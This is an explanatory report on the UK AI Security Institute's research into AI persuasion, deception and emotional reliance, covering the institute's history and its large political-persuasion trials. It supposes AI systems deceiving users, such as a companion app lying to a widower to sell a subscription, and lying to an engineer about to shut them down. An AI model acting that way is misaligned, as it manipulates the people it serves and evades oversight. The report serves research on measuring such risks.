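# Persuasion, emotional reliance and societal impact in the UK AI Security Institute's research

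## The institute, its terms and its ways of measuring influence on people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that studies the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It became known for testing whether new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon. Other researchers at the institute study whether a chatbot, in ordinary conversation, can change a person's political opinions, mislead someone who is on guard against it, or become company that a user finds hard to give up. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her team's work at the institute, Anna Gausen said that nearly 100,000 people had taken part in its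 experiments.

### What the institute can and cannot do

The institute tests and advises but does not regulate. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and voluntarily passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The department also said that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

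The institute has since changed departments, but its powers have stayed the same. When the government broke up the science department in July 2026, it moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). That September, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), that the institute had three purposes, none of which involves compelling anyone: building a scientific understanding of advanced systems, working with developers to strengthen them before release, and giving government independent evidence to act on.

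Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute's research but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI that would require these things.

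The institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. British law had no bearing on the request or on its reversal, which The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

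The institute does have influence with ministers. On 30 November 2026 it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute's view was that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Ministers mostly appeal to the companies. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Similarly, if the institute finds that a chatbot is unusually persuasive, or that its users grow attached to it in a harmful way, the developer has no duty to the institute to change anything.

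### The six risk domains

In May 2025 the institute published a research agenda, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which divides its work on specific risks into six domains:

- Cyber misuse: people using AI to support or carry out attacks on computer systems.
- Dual-use science: misuse of systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, which also have beneficial uses.
- Criminal misuse: AI assistance with a range of other crimes.
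- Autonomous systems: AI escaping control, or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
- Societal resilience: risks that arise once people deploy frontier AI widely and it interacts with the economy and social institutions.
- Human influence: AI manipulating, persuading, deceiving or imperceptibly influencing people.

The institute expects the list to change. It withholds some of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. Most of the research in the following chapters comes from the last two domains.

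### Human influence and its three parts

Gausen defines human influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This includes welcome influence, such as a chatbot talking a smoker into quitting, so showing influence is only the first step towards showing harm. To show influence, researchers have to find out what the person would have done, believed or felt without the AI.

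Her team divides the capability into persuasion, deception and relationship-seeking. Persuasion is a model's ability to convince users directly to adopt a belief or take an action. For example, a woman with no firm view on closing her street to cars might ask a chatbot about the plan, read half a dozen well-made arguments in favour and sign the petition. This counts as persuasion even if all the arguments are true.

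Deception means that the model deliberately and strategically misinforms the user. A shop's chatbot instructed to sell the more expensive of two washing machines might tell a customer that the cheaper one is out of stock when it isn't. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time because its information is out of date misinforms the customer but does not deceive them in this sense.

Relationship-seeking is behaviour that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner. Gausen's example is emotional mirroring. A user mentions a bad day at work, and the chatbot replies that its heart sank to hear it and that it hopes they will come back and talk tonight. This behaviour in the model may produce emotional reliance in the user, which means turning to AI for comfort or company so much that its absence or influence becomes harmful. The institute usually calls this "emotional dependence".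 Researchers have to measure the model's behaviour and the user's reliance separately, because a person can come to rely on a fairly cool, businesslike chatbot, and many people will find a gushing one merely irritating.

Gausen points out that the three often occur together in practice, as when a system lies to win a user over or draws on rapport to persuade. For example, a companion app might chat with a widower every evening for two months, remembering his wife's name and asking after his garden. One night it might warn him, falsely, that it will lose all their conversations at midnight, and then argue that a yearly subscription is the sensible way to keep them. The false warning would work because of the rapport built over those two months.

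The research agenda divides the subject slightly differently from Gausen's scheme. It groups persuasion, deception and manipulation together as overt attempts at influence, and it has a heading for "para-social" relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with AI systems or virtual characters. It also adds a category that Gausen does not list separately, imperceptible influence, which is the subtle steering of thoughts, feelings or behaviour for commercial or political ends. An example would be a chatbot that always mentioned a sponsor's brand first. Asking users about this influence would help little, because they would not have noticed it.

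### Harm to a user and harm to a society

The institute worries that AI may erode individuals' autonomy by steering them, and that steering large groups may create, in the agenda's words, "large-scale social instability". These harms can occur separately and require different evidence.

In one hypothetical case, a chatbot triggers a mental health crisis in one user in 50,000. The harm to those people is grave but too rare to move any national average, and an experiment with 3,000 participants would most likely include no such case. In another, a chatbot shifts ten million readers very slightly towards one side of a referendum. None of them has suffered anything they would complain of, but the combined shifts could matter in a close vote. An experiment could detect the shift if it were large enough, but it would not show how many people in the country talk to chatbots about referendums, how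 long the change of mind lasts, or what the other side's chatbots are doing in the meantime.

Researchers in the human influence domain mainly run laboratory studies of individual users, supplemented by surveys of public attitudes. Those in the societal resilience domain, new in 2025, set out to track how people and organisations use AI in practice, through adoption data, interviews, case studies and field observation. Their topics include widespread overreliance on AI and the mass spread of AI-generated content.

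### Five ways to measure influence

Gausen arranges the methods by how complex they are and how many resources they take. Refusal benchmarks are the simplest and the easiest to run at scale. A researcher writes a fixed set of requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for messages that make a user feel guilty about logging off, and counts how often the model complies. In the institute's tests for criminal misuse, for example, staff and government partners wrote queries about crime and reworded them to build a larger set, which the institute ran on several models. Another language model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

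The institute itself listed the weaknesses of that crime test: it used only text, looked only at compliance, and gave each model a single message at a time. A refusal benchmark for influence built the same way would share them. A model may agree to write propaganda but write it badly, and the score would not measure influence that nobody asked for, such as a companion chatbot discouraging users from saying goodbye. Benchmarks can also test for disclosure. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. It does not measure what users believe after an evasive answer.

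The next step up is an automated conversation, in which the researcher has the model under test talk to a simulated user over many turns. The transcripts show whether influencing behaviour emerges and when. This method catches behaviour that a single question cannot, such as flattery that builds up over twenty messages. However, if the simulated user says it has changed its mind, that is only more generated text, and only data from human beings can show whether real users would have done the same.

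In red-teaming, experts attack the model by hand. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, describes two styles. Testers either work through the steps of a set scenario or pursue a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model helps them get. This produces detailed examples of what the model can do under pressure, including things no benchmark author thought of. But red-teaming covers a narrow set of areas, and testers usually try each scenario only once, so it can't reliably measure how often a behaviour occurs. Specialists trying to provoke a chatbot also don't represent users such as teenagers who like talking to it.

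The fourth method, monitoring of usage data, uses logs of conversations after release. Gausen values it as a way to follow real behaviour, and it is the only one of the five that observes people using AI for their own reasons. Its weakness is that it makes it hard to separate cause from effect. If the heaviest users of a companion app turn out to be lonely, the logs alone are not enough to tell whether the app made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. The logs also don't record what users did after the chat, unless they came back and mentioned it. The method can only be used once the product is on the market, and an outside body needs the developer's help to see the logs.

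Randomised controlled trials with human participants are the most expensive method. Researchers recruit people, have them interact with AI under controlled conditions, and measure what they believe, feel or do afterwards. Gausen calls these trials the "gold standard" for measuring effects on behaviour and psychology, although she says evaluators use the first two methods most. Participants know they are in a study, which may change how they behave. Researchers also cannot ethically run the most dangerous tests, such as having a model defraud people of their savings to measure how well it can do so.

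### How a randomised trial works

A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance. In effect, a computer tosses a coin to decide whether each participant talks with a chatbot that argues for a policy or does something else. Because nothing about the participants affects the toss, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those the researchers didn't ask about. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference.

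The people who got tails are the control group. They answer the same questions at the same points, and their answers provide the missing "otherwise" in Gausen's definition. Interpreting a reported effect requires knowing what they did in the meantime. If they talk to a chatbot about an unrelated subject, the trial measures the effect of the arguments. If they read a leaflet making the same case, it measures what conversation adds to a leaflet, and the result will probably be smaller.

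The usual result is an average treatment effect. If Y(1) is the outcome a person would have after the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it, the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two outcomes occurs for each participant. Random assignment still makes it possible to estimate the average effect by subtracting the control group's average outcome from the treated group's.

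In the persuasion studies, a percentage point (pp) is one point on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, not a share of people or votes. If 2,000 people rate their agreement with a policy after the trial, and the treated half average 58 and the control half 50, the estimated effect is 8 pp. This could mean that everyone in the treated half moved by 8 points, or that one in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move at all. The average does not show which happened, and the difference matters to anyone worried about vulnerable users.

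Chance variation also affects how many people a study needs. If individual answers typically fall about 25 points above or below the average, a trial with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 7 points, nearly as large as the effect. Comparing two similar models might require a margin of half a point, which would take about 19,000 people per group. Gausen says the scale of her team's persuasion research, with 77,000 participants, made it possible to plot persuasiveness against model size.

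### Why influence tests need people, and what that costs before a release

Many cyber tests need no human participants. The institute often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, and a program can score whether it succeeds. By the time of the research agenda, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. A persuasive message has no comparable pass-or-fail result, because its effect depends on who reads it, what they thought beforehand, how long they have been talking to the system, and the setting.

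The institute also planned cyber studies with human participants, to see whether unskilled people do better with AI than with the internet alone. An automated score is not enough for these studies either, because they measure AI's effect on people.

Studies with human participants take time, and developers give outside testers little time before a release. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress. The lightest tier is fully automated. Its tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. Worrying or surprising results lead to a second tier with some manual work and expert red-teaming, which takes another week or two. Only the third tier, which takes several weeks, can include studies with human participants.

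Trials of emotional reliance take even longer. One of the trials Gausen describes ran for a month because it studied repeated exposure, and extra staff could not have shortened it. Recruiting participants beforehand and analysing the results afterwards add more time. A team that received a model two or three weeks before launch would therefore report its results after the public had started using the model.

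The institute's partial answer is to use slow studies with people to indicate what level of capability ought to cause concern, then use quick automated tests to check each new model for that level. This works only as far as the automated tests predict the results of the human studies, and the institute called whether they do an open scientific question. It named false negatives as one way the prediction could fail. In that case, a model passes the automated test, so nobody runs the human study that would have shown cause for concern.

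## How societal impacts entered the institute's agenda and changed within it, 2023 to 2026

From the beginning, the institute meant to test how AI affects what people believe and feel. Over the next three years, ministers and the institute's leaders regrouped the subject, dropped parts of it and split the rest in two. They gave reasons for only some of these changes.

### Societal harm in the papers of 2023

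In October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024) called the decision to publish it unusual because the paper included previously classified information. According to a later summary by the AI Safety Institute (2024), the paper set out three areas of risk: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. At this stage, societal impacts were therefore listed on the same level as misuse, which included weapons and cyberattacks.

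The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology referred to the discussion paper when it founded the institute the following month, and gave examples of societal harm. It said chatbots had encouraged harmful actions, promoted skewed or radical views and given biased advice. Realistic but false content could also reduce public trust in information in general.

The department then named four areas that the institute's early tests would probably cover. One was societal impacts, which included psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. The department included these because current systems already caused such harms, which would probably increase as AI became part of everyday life. Harms of this kind can grow even if the models don't improve, since a chatbot that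 gives slightly slanted advice can do more damage if ten times as many people use it. Testing a model's knowledge of biology, by contrast, is usually justified by the worry that the next model will be able to do something the last one could not.

For that reason, the department wanted societal tests both before and after release, supplemented by usage data and incident reports. It also suggested research on effects that are diffuse and hard to measure, and on ways to stop personalised assistants from putting users in a "filter bubble", where they see only views they already hold.

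Influence on people also came up in two of the other three areas. Under dual-use capabilities, the department listed human persuasion and large-scale disinformation campaigns alongside cybercrime and the acquisition of weapons. Under loss of control, it listed the ability to deceive human operators. Much the same skill appeared under three headings, depending on who was using it and on whom. A propagandist might use a model to write thousands of messages, each tailored to its reader, an ordinary product might change its users' opinions without anyone having planned it, and an AI system might lie to an engineer about to switch it off. A later government could therefore narrow or abolish the societal heading and still have grounds for studying persuasion.

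### Summerfield's appointment and the first published test

On 5 February 2024 Hogarth announced that Christopher Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as a research director to lead the work on societal impacts. Summerfield had begun collaborating with the AI company DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a Google DeepMind team working on how to supervise very capable systems, also joined as a research director. Yarin Gal was the third research director.

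In the same report, Hogarth wrote that Rumman Chowdhury, whom he had announced as a research director the previous October, would work with the institute in other ways, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. Chowdhury is best known for work on algorithmic fairness, but Hogarth did not say that the institute was deliberately replacing that subject with another, or that Summerfield was taking over a post meant for her.

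He defined the work more narrowly than the founding paper had. The institute would evaluate the direct impact of advanced systems on individuals and society, including how much interacting with these systems affects people and what tasks people use them for at work and in private. His definition no longer mentioned democracy, privacy or discrimination, though "society" could cover them.

Four days later the AI Safety Institute published its approach to evaluations. It used the same definition and added that Summerfield would have researchers, engineers and behavioural and social scientists. The institute said it had set its priorities after talking to industry and academia, choosing risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had the expertise or could find a partner who did. Hogarth had written that autonomous systems might "deceive humans", and the institute changed this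 to "persuade or deceive humans".

The document included an example of societal testing that looked at bias. Staff first repeated an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, who had shown that image generators reproduce and exaggerate stereotypes. They gave the same prompts to a wider and newer set of image models and kept the first 12 pictures from each. The newer models produced better pictures, but the stereotypes persisted. In some cases a request for a poor white person still produced mostly faces that were not white.

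Staff then designed their own test, on career advice. They wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The language model played the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommended a career based on what it had supposedly learned during the friendship. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less well off, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

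The institute chose careers because different jobs pay different wages, which would make the consequences concrete. The gap is very large, but it reflects only differences in what the model wrote. No teenager read the advice, so the test could not show whether anyone would have followed it, and it did not measure human influence as the institute now defines it. The institute had prepared the demonstration for the Bletchley summit, and it said the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluation research.

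In a second exercise, on misuse, staff asked a language model to invent the kind of persona someone might use to spread disinformation on a simulated social network. The institute called the result highly convincing and noted that an operator could produce thousands more with little time or effort. It did not report measuring whether people believed what such a persona posted.

The institute said it would base its future societal tests on realistic user behaviour, with a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts". Epistemic impacts are effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it. The institute was preparing user studies and arrangements for ethical oversight and data protection. It had therefore announced a move from bias in outputs towards effects on users a full year before a minister told it not to work on bias. The reason it gave was scientific, namely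 that it wanted tests that resembled real use.

### What the institute tested in 2024

In May 2024, Hogarth summarised the first broad set of results in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Staff had tested publicly available language models the month before. The tests covered cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards (measures to stop a model from helping with harm) and autonomous systems. Of the four strands in the February plan, only societal impacts were left out.

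Hogarth gave no reason for the gap, although he referred in the same report to February's list of planned tests. One possible reason is that Summerfield had been in post for only about three months, and his team was still building the ethical procedures that studies with human participants need. The models in the April exercise were already on the market, so pressure to finish before a product launch is a poor explanation. The team may also have withheld results, since the institute had said in February that it would publish only a selection.

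Elsewhere in the report, Hogarth argued that many risks come from the setting in which people deploy a model and are not inherent in the model, so the institute had to ask "whether society is resilient" as well as what a model can do. He announced that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would launch a programme on this at that week's AI summit in Seoul. The institute thus began using the term "societal resilience" as the name of a programme to strengthen society against AI risks, separate from model testing.

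By the institute's first anniversary, in November 2024, its list of tests again included societal impacts. In *Our First Year*, the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote that it now had sets of tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, safeguards and "the impacts on society". Among the concerns that called for measurement, they listed cyberattacks, AI resisting human control, and the possibility that someone might use AI to persuade and manipulate populations. The institute had evaluated 16 models, but Ilott and Leung did not say how many had gone through the societal tests or what those tests had found. They noted that much of the institute's material was too sensitive to release.

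Their account also shows that the institute could by then run studies with human participants. Staff were running "human uplift" studies, in which novices or computer science students use AI on a potentially harmful task and researchers measure whether it helps them. Those studies concern misuse, so the participants stand in for attackers. Studies of influence raise harder ethical questions because the participants stand in for victims, but they need much the same skills in recruitment and analysis.

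International agreement was further along on the other risks than on persuasion. At Seoul, 28 governments and other partners had agreed that frontier AI should not have certain capabilities without suitable protections. According to Ilott and Leung, the negotiated text singled out help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. They mentioned no equivalent for persuasion. They also reported that the institute was funding outside research into "systemic risks", which appears to have grown out of the Seoul programme.

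### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary since the change of government in July 2024, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. He said its scientists were working on the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. According to the published text, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and that was work for politicians.

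Ten days later Kyle (2025) set out the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A written statement of the same date on the UK Parliament website was softer. It said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" those matters and that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

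These wordings do not mean the same thing. In Munich and in the written statement, Kyle described what the staff were already doing, as though nothing had changed. In the letter he used the future tense and set a limit. The record supports him only in part. Misuse had come first in the institute's plans from the start, and its published evaluation priorities had never included freedom of speech, but they had included bias. The founding paper listed both biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the career-advice test looked for bias of this kind. To run it, staff had to decide what counted as bias, and they decided that a model should not give two otherwise identical teenagers different career advice because of their parents' jobs.

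Kyle gave Onwurah several reasons for the renaming. He said the new name better matched a focus on serious risks with security implications and what the public would expect of such a body. He also said that AI systems had clearly improved over the previous 18 months in the capabilities that matter most to national security. His own department, he added, was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presented the renaming as part of the government's programme for economic growth and also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic.

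None of this explains why Kyle brought up freedom of speech. He may have wanted to reassure people, in Britain or abroad, who suspected that government testing of chatbots would turn into policing what they say, but he did not give this as his motive. The timing has some bearing on this guess, since the speech came three days after an international AI summit in Paris, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

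Reactions centred on whether the institute's work would change along with its name. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" with his department's statement that the institute would no longer focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told the paper he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of that focus. He said the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some that the government had promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute. He added that it was unclear whether any plan to address them remained.

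Infosecurity Magazine went further and reported that the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats, although Kyle had also spoken of weapons, crime and systems escaping human control. Birtwistle's objection proved partly right. The institute stopped working on bias, as he had said it would, but continued its work on psychological effects.

An outsider could not have predicted this from what Kyle said in February. His speech and letter did not mention the study of persuasion, emotional attachment or psychological harm, and the words "such as" in the letter left open what else might fall outside the remit. He did discuss fraud and deepfakes, which work by deceiving people, so some research on deception had an obvious justification, but a study of whether lonely people grow attached to a chatbot did not.

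### Two domains in the agenda of May 2025

Three months later, the AI Security Institute published its research agenda, which listed Human Influence and Societal Resilience as separate domains among its six. The institute said it chose what to study by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on solutions. A risk can meet the first consideration through severe and widespread harm alone, without involving a hostile state or terrorists.

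Most of the subjects on the 2023 list had survived under new headings.

| Subject listed in November 2023 | Place in the agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human Influence |
| Psychological impacts | Human Influence, as attachment to chatbots and the effect of AI advice on wellbeing |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | No entry by name; Human Influence covers mass manipulation, and Societal Resilience covers the mass spread of AI-generated content |
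| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | None in either domain |
| Privacy harms | None, apart from a test of whether AI can manipulate people into giving up personal information |

The absence of bias follows from Kyle's letter. The near absence of privacy has no documented explanation.

The institute based its Human Influence work on the premise that people increasingly hand decisions over to AI systems, which may allow those systems to steer them. It planned to study persuasion by systems that use more than text, and to test whether models have "theory of mind", the ability to work out what another person knows or intends, which skilled deception requires. It also planned to measure how long contact with relationship-seeking models affects people's preferences, and whether asking AI for advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. It had already surveyed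 more than a thousand people about human-like chatbots, and most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

Societal Resilience started with more basic questions. The institute wrote that it was unclear how organisations in critical sectors were using AI, how fast adoption would be and how well British society would cope. It planned to focus on the sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it. Someone applying for a loan from a bank that screens applications with AI is in that position, even if they have never used a chatbot. The risks the institute listed went well beyond influence on individuals and included market instability when many AI agents interact, economic damage from changes in employment, and failures in infrastructure with AI built into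 its core systems.

The institute called Societal Resilience "a new research activity for 2025", but the name had come from the Seoul programme a year earlier. The new part was presumably the institute's own programme to track how people and organisations use AI.

The institute did not explain in its agenda why it split one workstream into two domains. The reason was most likely practical, since a psychologist who runs experiments on individual users needs different training, data and partners from a researcher who interviews hospital managers about the software they have bought. The definitions of the two domains also match the two halves of Summerfield's original brief, which were how AI affects the people who interact with it and what people use it for, and the split may simply have given each half its own staff.

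Another possible explanation is that the institute recast its societal research in the language of security to protect it after the renaming. Some evidence supports this. The institute justified its study of human-like deception partly by calling such behaviours "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", and it planned to apply its knowledge of influence to work on cyberattacks, where intruders often begin by tricking an employee. But the security argument was older than the renaming, although the institute had more use for it after February 2025. The government had already placed persuasion under misuse, and the deception of operators under loss of control, in November 2023, fifteen months before Kyle's speech.

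The agenda also suggests that the two newer domains had a lower standing. When the institute described its commitment to the most serious emerging risks, it gave cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples. The two newer domains appeared only in the full list.

### From the Trends Report to the letter of November 2026

The institute was still publishing on how AI affects its users sixteen months after it was renamed. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, included findings on political persuasion and emotional reliance alongside those on more familiar security risks. In June 2026 its publications page still had categories for Human Influence and Societal Resilience, as well as for cyber, control and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend). The disclosure benchmark RealityTest came out the same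 month.

In the second half of 2026 the government's attention moved strongly towards control of AI. On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the next day he read parts of their letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. Burnham read two passages, according to the transcript posted by Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament whose question had prompted him (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). In the first, the directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, they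 said they believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

The Straits Times attributed to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but those words were probably Burnham's own. In Byrne's transcript, they appear outside the quotation, as the prime minister's comment on the more guarded passage he had just read.

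Reporters quoted other parts of the letter. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, cited the directors' view that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. He also gave some of their evidence that AI is now building AI, including that OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

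None of these passages mentions persuasion, emotional reliance or other effects on users. That is weak evidence about the institute's priorities, because Burnham and journalists chose the quotations. Byrne had asked about cybercrime and about AI systems advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe, and Burnham read out the passages that answered him. Journalists then picked the most alarming lines on the same subject. The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell is also only four pages long, and was written to warn a prime minister about one development, not to set out a research agenda. The directors would have been unlikely to use it to announce an end to the work on human influence.

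The government's response is better evidence of what ministers had in mind. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the reach of bad actors.

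Influence on users could fall under the second and third principles if a developer's own data showed that a chatbot was making some of its users ill. The first principle is a poor fit, because a companion app that keeps people talking late into the night may be doing what its maker wants. The office also pointed to £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million, but did not mention research on persuasion or reliance. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, but the office did not list the risks they would cover.

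## The political persuasion experiments: design, size of effect and what made models persuasive

The institute's largest study of persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, used three experiments to test how well AI models could change British adults' minds about political questions. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political statements. They examined whether a model's persuasiveness depended on its size, its training, its instructions or the information it had about the user.

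Kobi Hackenburg, one of the two lead authors, works at the institute and at Oxford. Christopher Summerfield, who joined the institute to lead its societal impacts research, was one of the two senior authors. The team posted a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the study that December.

### Who took part and what they discussed

The three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, so each person took part in 1.8 experiments on average. In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) described the responses as participants, which counts someone who took part in all three experiments three times. AISI's summary for general readers, *How do AI models persuade?*, has "over 76,000" participants, and people often describe the study as having about 77,000. Hackenburg and colleagues added the number of people in the manuscript that *Science* accepted.

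| Experiment | Dates | Responses | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 December 2024 to 12 January 2025 | 29,560 | Are larger models more persuasive? |
| March | 7 March to 10 April 2025 | 27,605 | Can training make a model more persuasive? |
| April | 17 April to 9 May 2025 | 19,812 | How persuasive are the newest models, with and without such training? |

Repeat participation does not bias comparisons within an experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to a model each time. However, returning participants had already learned from an earlier debriefing that the AI was trying to persuade them, which may have made them warier than newcomers.

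Each political statement proposed a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public spaces. Ten came from YouGov polls, and the researchers chose these partly because public support was moderate, so opinions had room to change. They drew the other 697 from topics on YouGov's website and from statements written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, then checked the list by hand. They describe the full set as politically balanced, although they classified 49% of the 697 statements as leaning towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. This imbalance cannot explain why one model did better than another, because the researchers also assigned statements to participants at random.

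### One participant's session

The winter experiment recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to be adults in the UK and fluent in English. As a screening test, they wrote a few sentences about one thing they would change about the world, and a language model marked each answer as coherent or incoherent. A wish for less inequality would pass, for example, while "i like to buy cars" would fail. The consent form told participants that they might talk to an AI model. They gave their age, education and party, among other details, and answered two factual questions about politics, including one on the number of members of Parliament.

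The computer then gives Helen the statement on facial recognition. On scales from 0 to 100, she rates how far she supports the policy, whether it is a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse her "bad idea" score and average the three, which gives Helen a first rating of 41. She also explains in her own words that she worries about the police stopping the wrong person.

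The researchers now choose at random whether Helen will discuss facial recognition, which model she will talk to, which persuasion strategy it will use and whether it will see her rating and reasons. They have told the model to win her support for the policy without revealing that goal. If she already agreed, it would try to make her agree more strongly.

The model greets Helen and starts to argue. She has to stay for at least two turns and can continue for up to ten. Her fee is the same however long she stays, so she has no financial reason to go on after the second turn. The average persuasive conversation nevertheless lasted seven turns and nine minutes, though people outside a paid study may be less patient.

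Afterwards, Helen answers the same three questions. She sees how her rating has changed and explains why. She also says whether she enjoyed the conversation, learned a lot, heard strong arguments and felt understood. Participants in the winter experiment had another conversation, always with GPT-4o, about a statement from the larger set.

Finally, the researchers give Helen a written debriefing. They tell her that an AI wrote the messages, that they had designed it to be persuasive and that such systems can be inaccurate. They encourage her to think about why her views changed, if they did, and remind her that she can withdraw her answers. The debriefing does not correct specific claims from her conversation.

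Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants, depending on the experiment and conversation, left after they were assigned to a condition but before they gave their final rating. Among those assigned to the smallest model, 10.6% left, compared with 3.1% of the control group, perhaps because the model conversed poorly. If only the easily persuaded had stayed, the estimated effects would be too high. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results hardly changed.

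### The control group and the calculation of the effect

Most people in the control groups also talked to an AI, but about dogs, cats, phones, paper and digital books, or working at home or in an office. In the winter experiment, some read a short non-political message instead. They also rated a policy before and after the conversation or message, so comparing them with the treatment groups isolates the effect of the political argument.

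The researchers estimated this effect with an equation of the following form:

second rating = a + (effect × treated) + (b × first rating) + error

"Treated" is 1 for someone who had the political conversation and 0 for someone in the control group. The first-rating term corrects for small differences between the groups at the start. In the researchers' analysis of the March data, b was 0.79, meaning that people who began 10 points apart tended to end about 8 points apart.

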